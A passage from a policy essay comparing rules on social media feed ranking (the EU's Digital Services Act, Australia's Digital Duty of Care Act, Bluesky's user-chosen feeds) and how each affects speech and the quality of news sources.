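The two courts also set different limits on liability. The Munich court holds a company responsible for new sentences it produces but gives it more protection when it lists other people's pages. An ordinary ranked feed would presumably be protected, since it arranges posts that users wrote. Under Anderson, a platform can lose its Section 230 protection because of the arrangement itself. The Munich approach helps readers by identifying who is responsible when a summary garbles a newspaper's accurate report, but it doesn't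 address false articles that a feed passes on word for word.

### The EU's feed without profiling

Some rules are meant to reduce the ranking's influence on users without requiring anyone to judge posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling here means using personal data to predict a person's interests.

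The rule puts little restriction on speech, since no official decides which posts are true and anyone who likes the personalised feed can keep it. Its effect on source quality is harder to predict because the rule lets platforms choose how the alternative feed orders posts. TikTok's alternative feed shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so it still ranks by engagement, but it uses everybody's reactions instead of one person's. A reader who never clicks on rumours about crime could see more of them after switching profiling off, if her neighbours click on them often.

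A platform can also comply by showing posts from followed accounts, newest first. In the two main experiments, such feeds showed users more content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook, but more from news organisations on X.

People also have to find the option and keep it selected. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to change the settings on Facebook and Instagram after the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept returning users to the profiled feed.

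### Australia's choice of default

Australia has tried to deal with that problem directly through the Digital Duty of Care Act, which its Parliament passed on 25 November 2026. Under a policy called "My Feed, My Way", platforms will have to notify users and ask whether their default feed should include recommended posts or only posts from the friends and creators they follow. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) describes the choice as giving control to people, not government.

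GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts, but not their order. Some reports therefore went too far in calling this a move to chronological defaults. Nothing changes for users yet. The law lets the communications minister write the rules, the government is still consulting on them, and the wider duty takes effect after 12 months.

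The Greens and many experts wanted a stronger version, in which people would get algorithmic recommendations only if they asked for them. The minister, Anika Wells, rejected that, according to Rintoul's *Social media laws*. An opt-in rule would slightly resemble the card in Lamont, but it would apply to every subject, whereas the post office had singled out communist propaganda.

Giving users a choice of feed restricts speech very little. Most of the free-speech objections concern the rest of the act, which requires platforms to reduce foreseeable harms and sets fines of up to 5% of global revenue. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law*, quotes the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, who called the act "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it. The American ambassador said vague definitions of harm would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Mallesons'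 *Digital Duty of Care* (2026) makes a more specific criticism of the draft, which let the minister add new kinds of harmful material by decree and allowed companies to challenge a decree in court only for legal error.

The government compares the duty, much of which concerns protecting children, to safety standards for cars and toys. But people are more likely to disagree about whether an article is harmful than about whether a toy breaks. Keller's warning about over-enforcement applies here, because a platform faces a large fine for leaving up too much and usually none for taking down a lawful post.

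The act is unlikely to improve source quality directly. UTS (2026) expects that in practice the duty won't cover risks to democracy, elections or media freedom, which the EU's law does cover. The effect of the feed choice would depend on how platforms order the posts. Suppose a woman follows a careful newspaper that posts 20 times a day and a careless site that posts 60 times. She looks at 20 posts a day, spread evenly through the day.

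| How the feed orders posts from followed accounts | Posts seen from the newspaper | Posts seen from the careless site |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 5 | 15 |
| One from each account in turn | 10 | 10 |
| Her chosen favourites first (the newspaper) | 20 | 0 |

All three feeds could satisfy the Australian policy as the government has described it. The newest-first feed gives the careless site three quarters of the reader's attention because that site posts more, and a site can easily post more by copying stories. The third feed lets the reader act on her opinion of the newspaper, which the editorial reputation check depends on.

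In *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) argue for letting users name the sources they value most, or see and change what the ranking aims for. They say "the algorithm" cannot be switched off, because a chronological feed also follows rules about what to include and in what order.

### Ranking that users pick for themselves

Bluesky, a smaller social network, already lets people choose from what it calls a "marketplace of feeds". Anyone with the technical skill can write a feed and share it. The feed's operator runs a program that picks from Bluesky's public posts and sends back an ordered list, which Bluesky's app then displays. One feed might show only posts by scientists, and another might favour outlets with good source quality ratings.

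Letting readers choose among feeds run by different operators, as Bluesky does, handles the speech objections better than any of the other options. If a feed's operator misjudges a story, the story loses only the readers who chose that feed, and those readers can switch to another. Raters can disagree openly, and a government would have to pressure many operators instead of one company. However, Bluesky still moderates the network and decides which feed newcomers see first, so it keeps some of a gatekeeper's power.

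The effect on source quality depends mostly on how many people choose a feed that takes quality into account. If 5% of users pick one that halves the reach of low-quality sources, and everyone uses the network equally, those sources lose 2.5% of their total audience, which a publisher would hardly notice. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people who want a more reliable feed are less likely to have been reading those sources. Users can also pick a feed that favours content that flatters their side.

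Take-up might rise if platforms prompted people at the right moment. Braghieri and colleagues' reliability scores worked only when they came with buttons to follow or unfollow pages. Australia's notification could be a similar prompt if it offered a feed that prioritises well-rated publishers or ones the user trusts. Somebody would then have to decide which feeds to offer, and Mallesons found it unclear whether the government would accept any feeds beyond its two.
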